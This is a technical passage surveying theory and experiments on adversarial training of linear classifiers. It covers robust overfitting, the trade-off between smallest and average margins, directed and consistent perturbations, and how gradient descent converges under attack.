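These runs used inconsistent perturbations, which made 8% of the labels wrong. Those wrong labels could have caused the overfitting, so Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with consistent perturbations. The robust risks were similar to the earlier ones at each value of $d/n$ they tried, and the robust max-margin classifier again did worse than a penalised one. At this attack size, mislabelling therefore explains at most a small part of the overfitting.

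One of the paper's reviewers, quoted in Donhauser's replies, called consistency "a strong assumption" that seemed to suit mainly linear true rules. This objection matters little here because training with consistent perturbations serves only as a control.

### Theorem 4.1

Donhauser and colleagues also derived what happens in the limit of large data sets. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that $d$ and $n$ grow with $d/n$ tending to a constant $\gamma$, and that the attack size shrinks as $\epsilon=\epsilon_0/\sqrt d$ for a fixed $\epsilon_0$. The solution of the training problem then has three properties that settle down to fixed values:

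$$\langle\hat w,w^*\rangle\to\nu_\parallel,\qquad \|\hat w\|_2\to\nu,\qquad \frac{\|\hat w_\perp\|_1}{\sqrt d}\to\delta.$$

The standard and robust risks converge in probability to the formulas above with $u=\nu_\parallel/\nu$ and $t=\epsilon_0\delta/\nu$. The theorem covers every $\lambda>0$ as well as the robust max-margin classifier.

The attack size $\epsilon$ has to shrink as $d$ grows because weights spread over all $d$ coordinates have an $\ell_1$ norm of order $\sqrt d$, so an attack of fixed size could change the classifier's output by an amount that grows without bound. Donhauser told the reviewers that the robust margin can stay above zero in the limit only if $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, and that the resulting predictions match simulations with small attacks.

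The proof relies on the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, a tool for optimisation problems that contain a large random matrix. With one multiplier per training example, collected in a vector $v$, the training problem takes the form

$$\min_w\max_v\; v^\top Xw+\psi(v,w),$$

where $X$ holds the inputs and $\psi$ is convex in $w$ and concave in $v$. The theorem permits replacing the random term $v^\top Xw$ by $\|v\|_2\,g^\top w+\|w\|_2\,h^\top v$, where $g$ and $h$ are two random vectors with standard normal entries. In the limit the new problem has the same optimal value, and its solution has the same lengths and angles. But where the original contains $nd$ random numbers, the new one contains only $n+d$, and they enter through sums that settle down to averages as $n$ and $d$ grow. What remains is an optimisation over a handful of ordinary numbers, including $\nu_\parallel$, $\nu$ and $\delta$.

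The theorem requires $X$ to be independent of everything else in the problem, but the labels are a function of the first coordinate. Donhauser and colleagues therefore treat that coordinate separately and replace only the other coordinates.

This technique gives exact limits instead of bounds, which matters when comparing two methods. With only an upper bound for each, the method with the smaller bound could still have the larger risk. However, the limits have no simple formula. They must be computed numerically, which Donhauser and colleagues found unstable when $d/n$ is small. The claim that a penalty helps therefore rests on numerical solutions at particular settings. They proved the equations, but not an inequality that holds for every $d/n$ and $\epsilon_0$, so "provably" in the workshop title slightly overstates the result.

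For $\epsilon=0.05$, the risks in simulations on 1,000 examples follow the theoretical curves for both $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda\to0$. The penalty lowers the robust risk even when $d$ is several times $n$.

In the limit, training with consistent and with inconsistent perturbations gives the same risks. The only difference is that an inconsistent attack also perturbs the first coordinate, which adds at most $\epsilon_0/\sqrt d$ times one weight, and this vanishes. The share of mislabelled training inputs vanishes too, so we can't use the theorem to determine how much an 8% share matters. We need the simulation with consistent perturbations for that.

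### The average margin and the smallest margin

Theorem 4.1 predicts that the penalty helps but does not explain why. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty helps by controlling the length of the weights, which determines which training examples most influence their direction. Simulations with $n=1{,}000$, $d=8{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and consistent perturbations support this conjecture.

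With a light penalty the weights are long and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss, so training maximises the smallest robust margin. With a heavy penalty the weights are short and every $m_i$ is close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, $\log(1+e^{-m})\approx\log2-m/2$. All examples then count equally, and the training loss is about

$$\log 2-\frac12\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\epsilon\|w_\perp\|_1\Big).$$

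Minimising this at a given length of $w$ means maximising the average robust margin.

These two aims lead to different classifiers. The true rule's robust margin on an example is $|x_1|$, the size of the first coordinate, because a consistent attack has no effect on it. The mean of $|x_1|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. For small $s$, the probability that $|x_1|$ is below $s$ is about $0.80s$, so the smallest of 1,000 such values is on average about $1/(1{,}000\times0.80)=0.00125$. Many other classifiers have a far larger smallest margin, so there is little reason to expect a classifier chosen by that criterion to resemble the true rule. Adding data makes this worse, because the expected minimum is inversely proportional to $n$ while the average stays at 0.80.

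Inconsistent perturbations lower both figures by 0.1. The smallest robust margin of the true rule is then about $-0.099$, so the true rule does not fit the perturbed training data, and any classifier that does must differ from it.

High dimension makes it easy to raise the smallest margin. A training input with 8,000 coordinates has a squared length of about 8,000 and is nearly orthogonal to the other inputs. Adding $y_ix_i/80{,}000$ to the weights therefore raises the score of example $i$ by about 0.1 and hardly changes the other scores. The added vector has a Euclidean length of 0.001, but its $\ell_1$ norm is about 0.08 because it changes all 8,000 coordinates. This can give the adversary up to 0.008 more reach on every input.

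One such correction does little harm, but about 200 training examples lie within 0.26 of the true rule's boundary. A classifier that increases the margin on all of them puts small weights on thousands of useless coordinates. In an average margin, gains on these examples count no more than gains on any others, so training to maximise it is less likely to spread the weights this way.

The simulations are consistent with this account. As $\lambda$ falls, the smallest robust margin rises, the average robust margin falls and the $\ell_1$ norm of the normalised weights grows. The robust risk closely follows the $\ell_1$ norm. Donhauser and colleagues did not vary sparsity separately from the penalty, so this strong correlation does not yet establish cause. The risk formula supplies part of the causal link, since a larger $\|w_\perp\|_1$ at the same angle always means a higher robust risk.

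### What a heavily penalised classifier learns

When the penalty is very heavy, we can solve the training problem by hand. Let $\bar m=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$ be the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Minimising the linear approximation to the loss plus $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ gives weights proportional to $\bar m$ after soft thresholding every coordinate except the first. Soft thresholding moves each of these coordinates towards zero by $\epsilon$ and sets any with absolute value below $\epsilon$ to zero.

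The first coordinate of $\bar m$ is about 0.80. The other 7,999 have mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx0.032$, because they contain only sampling error. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the threshold is more than three standard deviations, so only about a dozen of these coordinates exceed it, and they get tiny weights. The attack therefore filters the signal from the sampling error, and the heavy penalty keeps the loss in the range where this filter applies to the average $\bar m$.

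The next table compares this solution with the true rule and the robust max-margin classifier. The figures for the robust max-margin classifier come from solving the limiting problem given by the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, with $d/n=8$ and the $\epsilon_0$ that matches $\epsilon=0.1$ at $d=8{,}000$.

| Classifier, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Smallest robust margin | Average robust margin | Standard risk | Robust risk |
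|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Very heavy ridge penalty | below 0 | 0.80 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Robust max-margin | 0.26 | 0.57 | 7% | 30% |

On a training set like this, no classifier can have an average robust margin much above 0.80, so the true rule is almost the best possible by that measure. However, it is about 200 times worse than the best when judged by its smallest margin. The robust max-margin classifier is close to the true direction, with a cosine of 0.97, and its low standard risk shows that it has learned the rule quite well. Most of its robust risk comes from a reach of about 0.38, which lets the adversary flip nearly a quarter of all inputs that the classifier would otherwise get right.

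The benefit depends heavily on the size of the attack relative to the sampling error. At $\epsilon=0.05$ the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations, and about 900 useless coordinates still pass it. By the same calculations, the heavily penalised classifier has a standard risk of 19% and a robust risk of 51%, against 20% and 63% for the robust max-margin classifier, so the penalty still helps under attack but barely improves ordinary predictions. The filter also suits a true rule that uses one input. If the signal were spread over hundreds of coordinates with small weights, a threshold of 0.1 would remove much of it along with the sampling error.

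This suggests that the squared Euclidean norm is not the best quantity to penalise. Adding the penalty $\lambda_1\|w\|_1$ raises the threshold from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+2\lambda_1$. At $\epsilon=0.05$, setting $\lambda_1=0.025$ restores the threshold of 0.1 on the useless coordinates and reduces the standard risk from 19% to about 2%. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studies the choice of penalty systematically, again with exact limits for normal inputs. It finds that penalising the dual norm of the attack, which for $\ell_\infty$ attacks is the $\ell_1$ norm, can greatly improve both robustness and accuracy. The choice of penalty matters more as the attack grows, at least when data are scarce.

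### Related evidence on large smallest margins

A later paper, *Tight bounds for maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifiers* (Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang, 2022), proves that a related classifier has the same weakness without any attack at test time. The related classifier maximises the smallest score relative to $\|w\|_1$. The robust max-margin classifier tends to this classifier if we increase an inconsistent $\ell_\infty$ attack until the training data are only just separable.

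For noise-free labels and a sparse true rule, they proved that the classifier's standard risk shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier upper bounds for arbitrary true rules had the same rate, so the classifier gains almost nothing from sparsity. Classifiers that maximise the average margin under an $\ell_1$ constraint achieve a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ or faster for sparse rules. At these rates, halving the risk takes eight times as many examples when maximising the smallest margin and four times as many when maximising the average margin.

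Stojanovic and colleagues give the same explanation as the earlier paper, that the classifier overfits to examples near the decision boundary. They put the margin of the true rule at order $1/\sqrt n$. For normal inputs it is smaller, of order $1/n$, by the calculation that gave 0.00125 above. The smaller margin strengthens their explanation because it widens the gap between the true rule and the classifier that training selects.

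Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, had already seen the two margins move in opposite directions on real images. They trained logistic regression by gradient descent, without an attack, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The smallest margin kept rising towards its maximum, while the average distance to the decision boundary dropped sharply after the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. The average distance also fell on test images, so a smaller change was enough to change the predicted label of a typical image.

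Wu and Yu's data have no known true rule, and they note that the two margins do not conflict on some data sets. Still, their experiment makes it less likely that the conflict occurs only with normally distributed inputs and a rule that uses one coordinate. They proposed adding a reward for the average margin to the training objective, with a cap on each example's contribution so that a few distant examples could not dominate.

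### Wrong labels that lower the robust risk

If maximising the smallest margin causes the overfitting, anything that prevents that maximisation should help, even corrupting the data. Donhauser and colleagues tested this by flipping a fraction of the training labels, from none up to half. They used 1,000 examples, 8,000 coordinates, consistent perturbations and $\epsilon=0.1$, and averaged the results over five data sets.

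With few flipped labels, the unpenalised classifier could still fit all the perturbed training data, including the points with wrong labels, and its training loss went to zero. With more flipped labels, no classifier could fit all the perturbed data, and the training loss stayed above zero. At moderate levels of label noise, the unpenalised classifier had a lower robust risk than the one trained on perfect labels.

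The attack is essential here because without it, a linear model with 8,000 weights can fit any labels on 1,000 such inputs. Fitting arbitrary labels requires spreading the weights over many coordinates, and under an $\ell_\infty$ attack each unit of $\ell_1$ norm lowers every margin by $\epsilon$. With enough wrong labels, no weights can give every example enough margin to offset this reduction. The weights then stay at a finite length, and the examples with the smallest margins no longer determine the classifier alone.

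Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, worked out how flipped labels act as a penalty. Suppose each label flips with probability $\rho$. For fixed weights, the expected training loss is then

$$(1-2\rho)\Big(\hat L(w)+\frac{2\rho}{1-2\rho}\,\hat Q(w)\Big),$$

where $\hat L$ is the loss with the correct labels and $\hat Q$ is the expected loss with completely random labels. Random labels carry no signal, so a classifier does badly on them if it makes confident predictions. Under attack they also penalise spread-out weights. Because the logistic loss is convex, $\hat Q(w)$ is then at least $\log(1+e^{\epsilon\|w_\perp\|_1})$, which grows with the $\ell_1$ norm.

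Lee and Barber also bounded the loss, on unattacked test inputs, of a linear classifier trained on corrupted labels. The flip rate that minimises their bound is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, so this rate shrinks with more data. Their theorem requires many more examples than coordinates, so it does not cover the experiment at $d/n=8$. It also gives only an upper bound on the loss, and the best flip rate for a given problem may be zero.

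Donhauser and colleagues advise against adding wrong labels to make a classifier more robust. At every noise level they tested, a classifier with the best ridge penalty had a lower robust risk than the unpenalised one. Flipping labels discards information to get an effect that a penalty achieves directly. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether noise is the only cause of robust overfitting, since in that case adding it should have made the unpenalised classifier worse.

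### Training without an attack and with an l2 attack

Donhauser and colleagues ran two further controls, and in both the ridge penalty had almost no effect. In one, they trained on unperturbed inputs and tested with an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1. Neither risk showed overfitting, but the robust risk was already at its maximum whenever $d$ exceeded $n$, so overfitting could not have raised it there.

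The robust risk is high because ordinary training does not filter out the useless coordinates. Under a very heavy penalty, it returns the direction of the plain average $\bar m$. At $d/n=8$, this direction has a cosine of only 0.27 with the true weights, which gives a standard risk of 41%. When the weights are scaled to length 1, their $\ell_1$ norm outside the first coordinate is about 69. An attack of size 0.1 can therefore move a score by 6.9, or nearly seven standard deviations, which is enough to flip practically every prediction. The maximum-margin classifier is close to a similar average because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so changing $\lambda$ makes little difference. The standard risk is the more informative result of this control, because it had room to change and the penalty did not noticeably improve it.

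In the other control, they trained with inconsistent $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5 and tested with consistent ones of the same size. The risks were again high, and even the best ridge penalty barely changed them. An $\ell_2$ attack gives sparse weights no advantage over spread-out ones with the same $\ell_2$ norm, so the robust max-margin classifier is the same as the ordinary maximum-margin classifier.

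The ridge penalty improved the direction when the training attack penalised the $\ell_1$ norm, but hardly at all in the two controls, where training used either no attack or one that penalised the Euclidean norm. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that maximising a margin is harmful whatever the attack.

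## Attacks along the true signal and attacks that leave it unchanged

Adversarial training can leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training does, even against the attack used in training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved this for linear classifiers on noise-free data. Their adversary weakens the signal, the informative part of the input, much as a sticker hides part of a stop sign. Training against it therefore discourages the classifier from using the signal. The $\ell_\infty$ attack of the previous section acted mostly on useless coordinates, so training against it discouraged the classifier from using those instead.

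### One informative coordinate

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the first coordinate of the input equals $y\,r/2$. The other $d-1$ coordinates are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the label. The true weights are again $w^*=(1,0,\dots,0)$. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by at most $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon<r/2$, this change cannot move an input across the true boundary, so the true rule has zero robust risk and every perturbed training input keeps its correct label.

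Clarysse and colleagues call these perturbations consistent because they preserve the label. In the earlier sections, consistent perturbations are orthogonal to $w^*$, but these are parallel to it and change the true score. The paper's other term for them, directed attacks, avoids the confusion.

Training leads to the robust max-margin classifier, which we can find by hand. Let the weights have length 1, with $w_1$ on the first coordinate and a vector $v$ on the rest, and let $\tilde x_i$ be the useless coordinates of example $i$. An attack of size $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ lowers every score by $\epsilon_{\text{train}}w_1$, so the smallest robust margin is

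$$w_1\Big(\frac r2-\epsilon_{\text{train}}\Big)+\min_i\, y_i\langle v,\tilde x_i\rangle .$$

Let $g$ be the largest margin that the useless coordinates can provide on their own, with weights of length 1. It is positive whenever $d-1>n$, because there are then enough coordinates to separate any set of labels by accident. For a given length of $v$, the second term is at most $g\|v\|_2$. Maximising the sum subject to $w_1^2+\|v\|_2^2=1$ gives

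$$\frac{w_1}{\|v\|_2}=\frac{r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}}}{g}.$$

On a new input under an attack of size $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$, the label times the score is $w_1(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{test}})$ plus a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma\|v\|_2$. The robust risk is the probability that this is negative:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{test}})(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}})}{\sigma g}\right).$$

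It rises with $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ for every test attack smaller than $r/2$, and also when there is no test attack.

The smallest of the $n$ scores cannot exceed their average, which is largest when $v$ points along the mean of the vectors $y_i\tilde x_i$. That mean is purely sampling error and has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, so $g$ cannot be much larger than this. When $d$ is much larger than $n$, the $\tilde x_i$ are also nearly orthogonal, so the same $v$ gives every example nearly the same score and $g$ is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$.

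This agrees with Theorem 3.1 of Clarysse and colleagues, who bound $g$ through the singular values of the data matrix. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the increase in risk, but this part contains two slips. The printed constants lack one factor of $\sigma$, which makes no difference when $\sigma=1$. A factor of 2 is also missing from the normal density, so the proof covers a narrower range of attacks than the theorem states. Neither slip affects the formula for the robust risk.

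### Fifty examples in a thousand dimensions

With $r/2=3$, $\sigma=1$, $d=1{,}000$, $n=50$ and a test attack of size 1.5, $g$ is about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$. After ordinary training, the robust risk is $\Phi(-3\times1.5/4.47)$, or about 16%. Training against the test attack raises it to $\Phi(-1.5\times1.5/4.47)$, or about 31%.

| Training attack | Cosine with true weights | Standard risk | Predictions the attack can change | Robust risk |
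|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 37% | 13% | 43% |

These figures use the approximate value of $g$. Its typical value for 50 examples is slightly smaller, about 4.36, which lowers the first two robust risks to 15% and 30%. The paper's bounds place $g$ between 3.1 and 5.9 with 95% probability. An unusual training set could therefore change both risks considerably, but not their order, because the risk rises with the training attack for any positive $g$.

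Adversarial training normally makes predictions harder to change but loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. With a training attack of 1.5, this classifier becomes less accurate and its predictions become easier to change. A training attack of 2.5 makes the predictions harder to change, but only because the classifier hardly uses the signal any more. In the simulations of Clarysse and colleagues with the same $r$, $d$ and $n$, the share of predictions that the adversary can change also rises slightly and then drops sharply as the training attack grows.

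In the main simulations, the signal is twice as strong ($r/2=6$) and the test attack has size 4. The formula then gives a robust risk of 0.4% after ordinary training and 19% after adversarial training against the same attack. Ordinary training therefore learns the task very well, and adversarial training produces a worse classifier. The simulations ran for up to ten million passes through the data because convergence to a maximum-margin direction is very slow.

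Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to an adversary that need not know where the signal is and can perturb any coordinates, provided the sizes of the perturbations sum to at most $\epsilon$. This adversary does the most damage by applying the whole perturbation to the coordinate with the largest weight. In the example, a training attack of 1.5 leaves the signal with more than three times the weight of any other coordinate, so the adversary still targets the signal.

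### Why a ridge penalty does not help here

In the previous section, a ridge penalty lowered the robust risk because it led training to maximise the average robust margin instead of the smallest. On these data, the penalty leaves the robust risk at about 31% because it barely changes the direction of the weights. Under a very heavy penalty, the weights are proportional to the average of the perturbed training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This average has $r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ in its first coordinate and sampling error of total length 4.47 in the others. The robust max-margin classifier has nearly the same proportions, with $g\approx4.36$ in place of 4.47.

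The true rule does worse by either criterion. Against a training attack of 1.5, it has a robust margin of 1.5 on every example, while the robust max-margin classifier achieves about 4.6 on nearly all of them. All examples here are equally far from the true boundary, so the overfitting cannot come from training giving too much influence to a few examples near the boundary, as it did in the previous section. It happens because the useless coordinates provide more margin than the signal does, and the training attack weakens the signal further.

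More data reduces $g$ and improves both classifiers. In the example, the gap between their robust risks peaks at about 16 percentage points near $d/n=11$. It narrows at higher ratios because ordinary training also fails to learn the signal. Clarysse and colleagues also observed this in their simulations.

Once $n$ exceeds about $2d$, the useless coordinates alone can no longer separate the training labels. Any weight on them lowers the smallest margin, so ordinary and adversarial training both return exactly the true rule. With enough data, adversarial training in this model therefore stops doing harm, but it never does better than ordinary training.

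### The same effect on images

On images, more data does reverse the effect. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in photographs of birds pasted onto random backgrounds. In one test, the adversary could brighten or darken the bird, but not the background, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training with fewer than 200 training images and a lower one with more. When the adversary instead applied motion blur to the bird, adversarial training hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, when the adversary covered part of each picture with a small black mask.

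The bird classifiers were networks already trained on a large image collection. In the comparisons across sample sizes, their standard error after ordinary training was below 10% even for the smallest training sets. With few training images, adversarial training made the predictions only slightly harder to change and caused many more mistakes on ordinary images. The gain in robustness outweighed the added mistakes when there were many training images.

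The linear theorem does not predict this reversal. A likely reason is that images contain several informative features, some of which the adversary cannot weaken, and that a network needs enough examples to learn them. The linear model has only one informative feature, so adversarial training cannot find others.

Regularisation did not remove the effect. The researchers tuned the ridge penalty (weight decay) and the step size for low robust error on held-out images. With 20 bird images and the lighting attack, they also stopped each run at its lowest held-out robust error. Adversarial training still averaged a robust error of 33.5%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary training.

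On 500 CIFAR-10 images, Clarysse and colleagues varied how many mask positions the training attack tried before choosing the most harmful one. Trying more positions raised the final robust error, as the linear theory suggests, because the mask then covers the informative part of the picture more often.

Control experiments used attacks that do not target the bird. Adversarial training against small $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations lowered the robust error even with few images, though it raised the standard error. Only the $\ell_2$ result is informative here, because in the $\ell_\infty$ test ordinary training already had a robust error of 100%, so adversarial training could not have raised it.

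The experiment closest to the theorem used logistic regression, a linear model, to distinguish two hand gestures in 300 infrared pictures. The robust error rose with the size of the mask used in training. Because the model is linear, the researchers could display its weights as a picture, which showed that training with larger masks had moved weight from the hand to the background.

### When a consistent attack exists

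In their work on the existence of consistent attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues analyse the opposite case, where the adversary cannot touch the signal. As in the regression problem, a consistent $\ell_2$ perturbation can move the score by at most $\epsilon\|w_\perp\|_2$, where $w_\perp$ is the part of the weights orthogonal to $w^*$. To change the prediction, it has to push the score past zero, so a successful consistent attack on the input $x$ exists exactly when

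$$\epsilon\,\|w_\perp\|_2\ \ge\ |\langle w,x\rangle| .$$

For other norms, the dual-norm distance from $w$ to the line through $w^*$ replaces $\|w_\perp\|_2$. The condition does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. If they are normal with mean 0 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the score is normal with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, and the share of inputs with a successful consistent attack is

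$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\|w_\perp\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)-1 .$$

For example, suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the attack has size 0.5, and the weights have length 1 and a cosine of 0.354 with the true weights, which is the minimum-norm interpolator's cosine at $d/n=8$. Then $\|w_\perp\|_2=\sqrt{1-0.354^2}\approx0.935$, and the share is $2\Phi(0.468)-1$, or about 36%. The paper mostly uses variance $1/d$, which makes scores smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. In 1,000 dimensions, an attack of size 0.5 would then succeed on almost every input.

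An adversary that can perturb in any direction could change 38% of the predictions in the example, hardly more than the consistent adversary. Vilucchio and colleagues prove more generally that, with noise-free labels, a consistent $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ causes exactly as much robust risk as an unrestricted attack of size $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho=\|w_\perp\|_2/\|w\|_2$. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.935. For a classifier with a cosine of 0.97 it would be 0.24, so the restriction to consistent perturbations matters much more when the classifier is already close to the true rule.

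Even at the same cosine, a classifier is easier to attack if its unwanted weights lie on low-variance directions than if they lie on high-variance ones. Vilucchio and colleagues prove this for inputs whose variances fall off as a power law. If the directions orthogonal to $w^*$ had variance 0.25 instead of 1, the score would usually be closer to zero, but the adversary could still change it by the same amount. The share of vulnerable inputs would rise from 36% to 57%.

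### Three ways to count the errors

A prediction that an adversary can change is not always a correct one, so the share of vulnerable inputs overstates the damage. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore compare three error measures:

- The robust error is the robust risk against perturbations in any direction.
- The consistent robust error allows only consistent perturbations. It includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.
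- The consistent boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier gets right at first and wrong under a consistent attack.

The consistent robust error is the sum of the standard risk and the consistent boundary error. In the example with cosine 0.354, the standard risk is 38.5% and the consistent boundary error is 19.2%, so the consistent robust error is 57.7%. The robust error is 59.1%. A consistent adversary can change 36% of predictions, of which about 17 percentage points are wrong predictions that would become right.

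The directed attacks of Clarysse and colleagues show why the robust error and the consistent robust error differ. These attacks change the true score but keep the true label, so the consistent robust error excludes them. The robust error includes them, but it also includes perturbations that change the true label. The damage from all label-preserving attacks together therefore lies between the two measures.

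The consistent boundary error can be misleading on its own. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a consistent boundary error of zero, because no attack can change its output, but it is wrong half the time.

### Adding features

Vilucchio and colleagues study overparameterisation with a model in which $d$ hidden variables determine the label but the learner sees $p$ features. When $p$ is at least $d$, the first $d$ features are the hidden variables plus noise, and the rest are noise alone. The labels are noise-free, and the adversary perturbs the hidden variables. The researchers derived exact limits for adversarial training with a ridge penalty, choosing the training attack and the penalty together to minimise the error.

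As the number of features per training example, $p/n$, rises over the plotted range, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stay roughly constant or rise slightly. The consistent robust error falls, because the standard risk falls by more than the consistent boundary error rises. With extra features the classifier gets more inputs right, which also gives the adversary more correct predictions to turn into errors. More training data, by contrast, lowers all three errors.

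A small neural network showed the same three trends on data from this model, with $p$ between 1,000 and 16,000. Results were more mixed on features computed from handwritten digits and photographs of shoes. The consistent boundary error rose with $p$, but the consistent robust error could rise or fall depending on the number of examples. Because a consistent attack requires a known true rule, the labels came from a linear rule fitted to those features rather than from the real image labels.

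Under the model, the two consistent measures should level off for extremely large $p/n$, although the paper also states that their trends reverse because the classifier's correlation with the true rule vanishes. When $p$ is very large, the noise in different training examples is nearly orthogonal and acts like an additional ridge penalty, which does not destroy the correlation. With as many examples as hidden variables and a heavy penalty, a direct calculation gives a cosine that tends to about 0.62 as $p$ grows. The published equation for the correlation appears to lack a factor of $\sqrt{p/d}$, so the simulations are the better guide to what extra features do.

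### Choosing the perturbations for training

Which weights training penalises depends on the perturbations. Perturbations along the signal penalise the weight on the signal, consistent $\ell_2$ perturbations penalise only $w_\perp$, and $\ell_2$ perturbations in any direction penalise the length of the whole weight vector.

The table shows how much this matters for 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, with all attacks of size 1.5. Consistent perturbations reduce the margin that the useless coordinates can provide from $g$ to $g-\epsilon$ and leave the signal at full strength.

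| Perturbations used in training | Standard risk | Robust risk, attack along the signal | Robust risk, consistent $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the signal | 16% | 31% | 69% |
| None, or $\ell_2$ in any direction | 2% | 16% | 30% |
| Consistent $\ell_2$ | 0.1% | 6% | 6% |

Training with consistent perturbations gives the lowest risk in every column, including the one for attacks along the signal. The common advice to train against the attack expected at test time is therefore wrong for this model when the adversary targets the signal and examples are scarce. Clarysse and colleagues hypothesise that, with small training sets, it is better to avoid training attacks that may heavily reduce the class information, whatever the attacks at test time. The table supports this hypothesis for linear classifiers, but their image experiments did not test it.

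The existence condition of Vilucchio and colleagues leads to a similar choice for consistent attacks, because a classifier resists them if its weights outside the true direction are small compared with its typical score. Training with consistent perturbations shrinks those weights. If the true rule is unknown, a dual-norm penalty can replace this training.

Training against perturbations that fall mainly on useless coordinates can also work. In the same example, training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of only 0.1 reduces the robust risk for the attack along the signal to about 3% or less, because the true rule uses a single coordinate. For the bird pictures, the nearest equivalent would be to perturb the background and leave the bird unchanged. But with several hundred pictures, training on the altered birds beat ordinary training, so the better choice depends on the amount of data.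 Comparing both on held-out pictures under the expected attack would show which is better.

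## Gradient descent, coordinate descent and the norm that training minimises

A robust margin is a score divided by the length of the weights, so the robust max-margin classifier depends on how we measure length. The previous sections used the Euclidean norm because gradient descent implicitly minimises it. Other training algorithms minimise other norms and can reach very different classifiers from the same perturbed training data. In this section, adversarial training always uses inconsistent perturbations, which are limited only in size.

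### How fast gradient descent converges

In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied linear classifiers trained adversarially with gradient descent. If the attack is small enough for some linear classifier to classify every perturbed training input correctly, the weights grow without bound and their direction converges to that of the robust max-margin classifier in the Euclidean norm. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, this is the ordinary max-margin classifier, so the attack does not change the limiting direction.

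Training with an $\ell_2$ attack can greatly speed up convergence to the limit direction. After $T$ steps, the distance to the limit is of order $1/\log T$ with ordinary training and about $1/\sqrt T$ with an attack whose size $\epsilon$ is chosen to suit $T$. Near the limit, the loss is roughly $e^{-(\gamma-\epsilon)\|w\|_2}$, where $\gamma$ is the maximum margin. If $\epsilon$ is close to $\gamma$, the norm $\|w\|_2$ must become very large before the loss is small. The part of $w$ that points away from the limit direction grows more slowly than $\|w\|_2$, so $w$ points closer to the limit as it gets longer.

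*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) bounds the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a margin of $\epsilon<\gamma$. With a training attack of size $\epsilon$, the number is polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)$, but without an attack it may be exponential. In the exponential case, halving $\gamma-\epsilon$ roughly squares the number of steps, whereas in adversarial training it only multiplies the bound by a constant.

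They also studied a version without gradients. In each round, it adds the worst perturbed inputs to the training set and then picks any linear classifier that gets every example in the enlarged set right. Even on a training set of two opposite points, the margin can stay small for a number of rounds that is exponential in $d$, because high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far apart and the classifier can tilt towards a new one in each round. Fitting all the perturbed examples found so far is therefore not enough for a large margin. The large margin comes from the implicit bias of gradient descent.

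Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, convergence is slow again. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proved that for any constant step size, the distance to the limit after $t$ steps is at most of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. On one data set with two examples, the distance approaches $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ itself, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The earlier proof by Li and colleagues gave a weaker rate and needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension.

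Large steps can also keep the loss high for a long time. For any number of steps $T$, Feng and Paudice construct a single training example on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after $T$ steps, whatever the step size. The example has one strong coordinate and a huge number of very weak ones. The attack pushes each weak coordinate's weight towards zero, but every step overshoots, and these small overshoots add up to a large $\ell_1$ norm. The direction still converges eventually, but training may end long before then in practice.

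### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent is a form of steepest descent, which at each step chooses the update that lowers the loss fastest among all updates of the same size. Measuring size in the $\ell_2$ norm gives gradient descent. The $\ell_1$ norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

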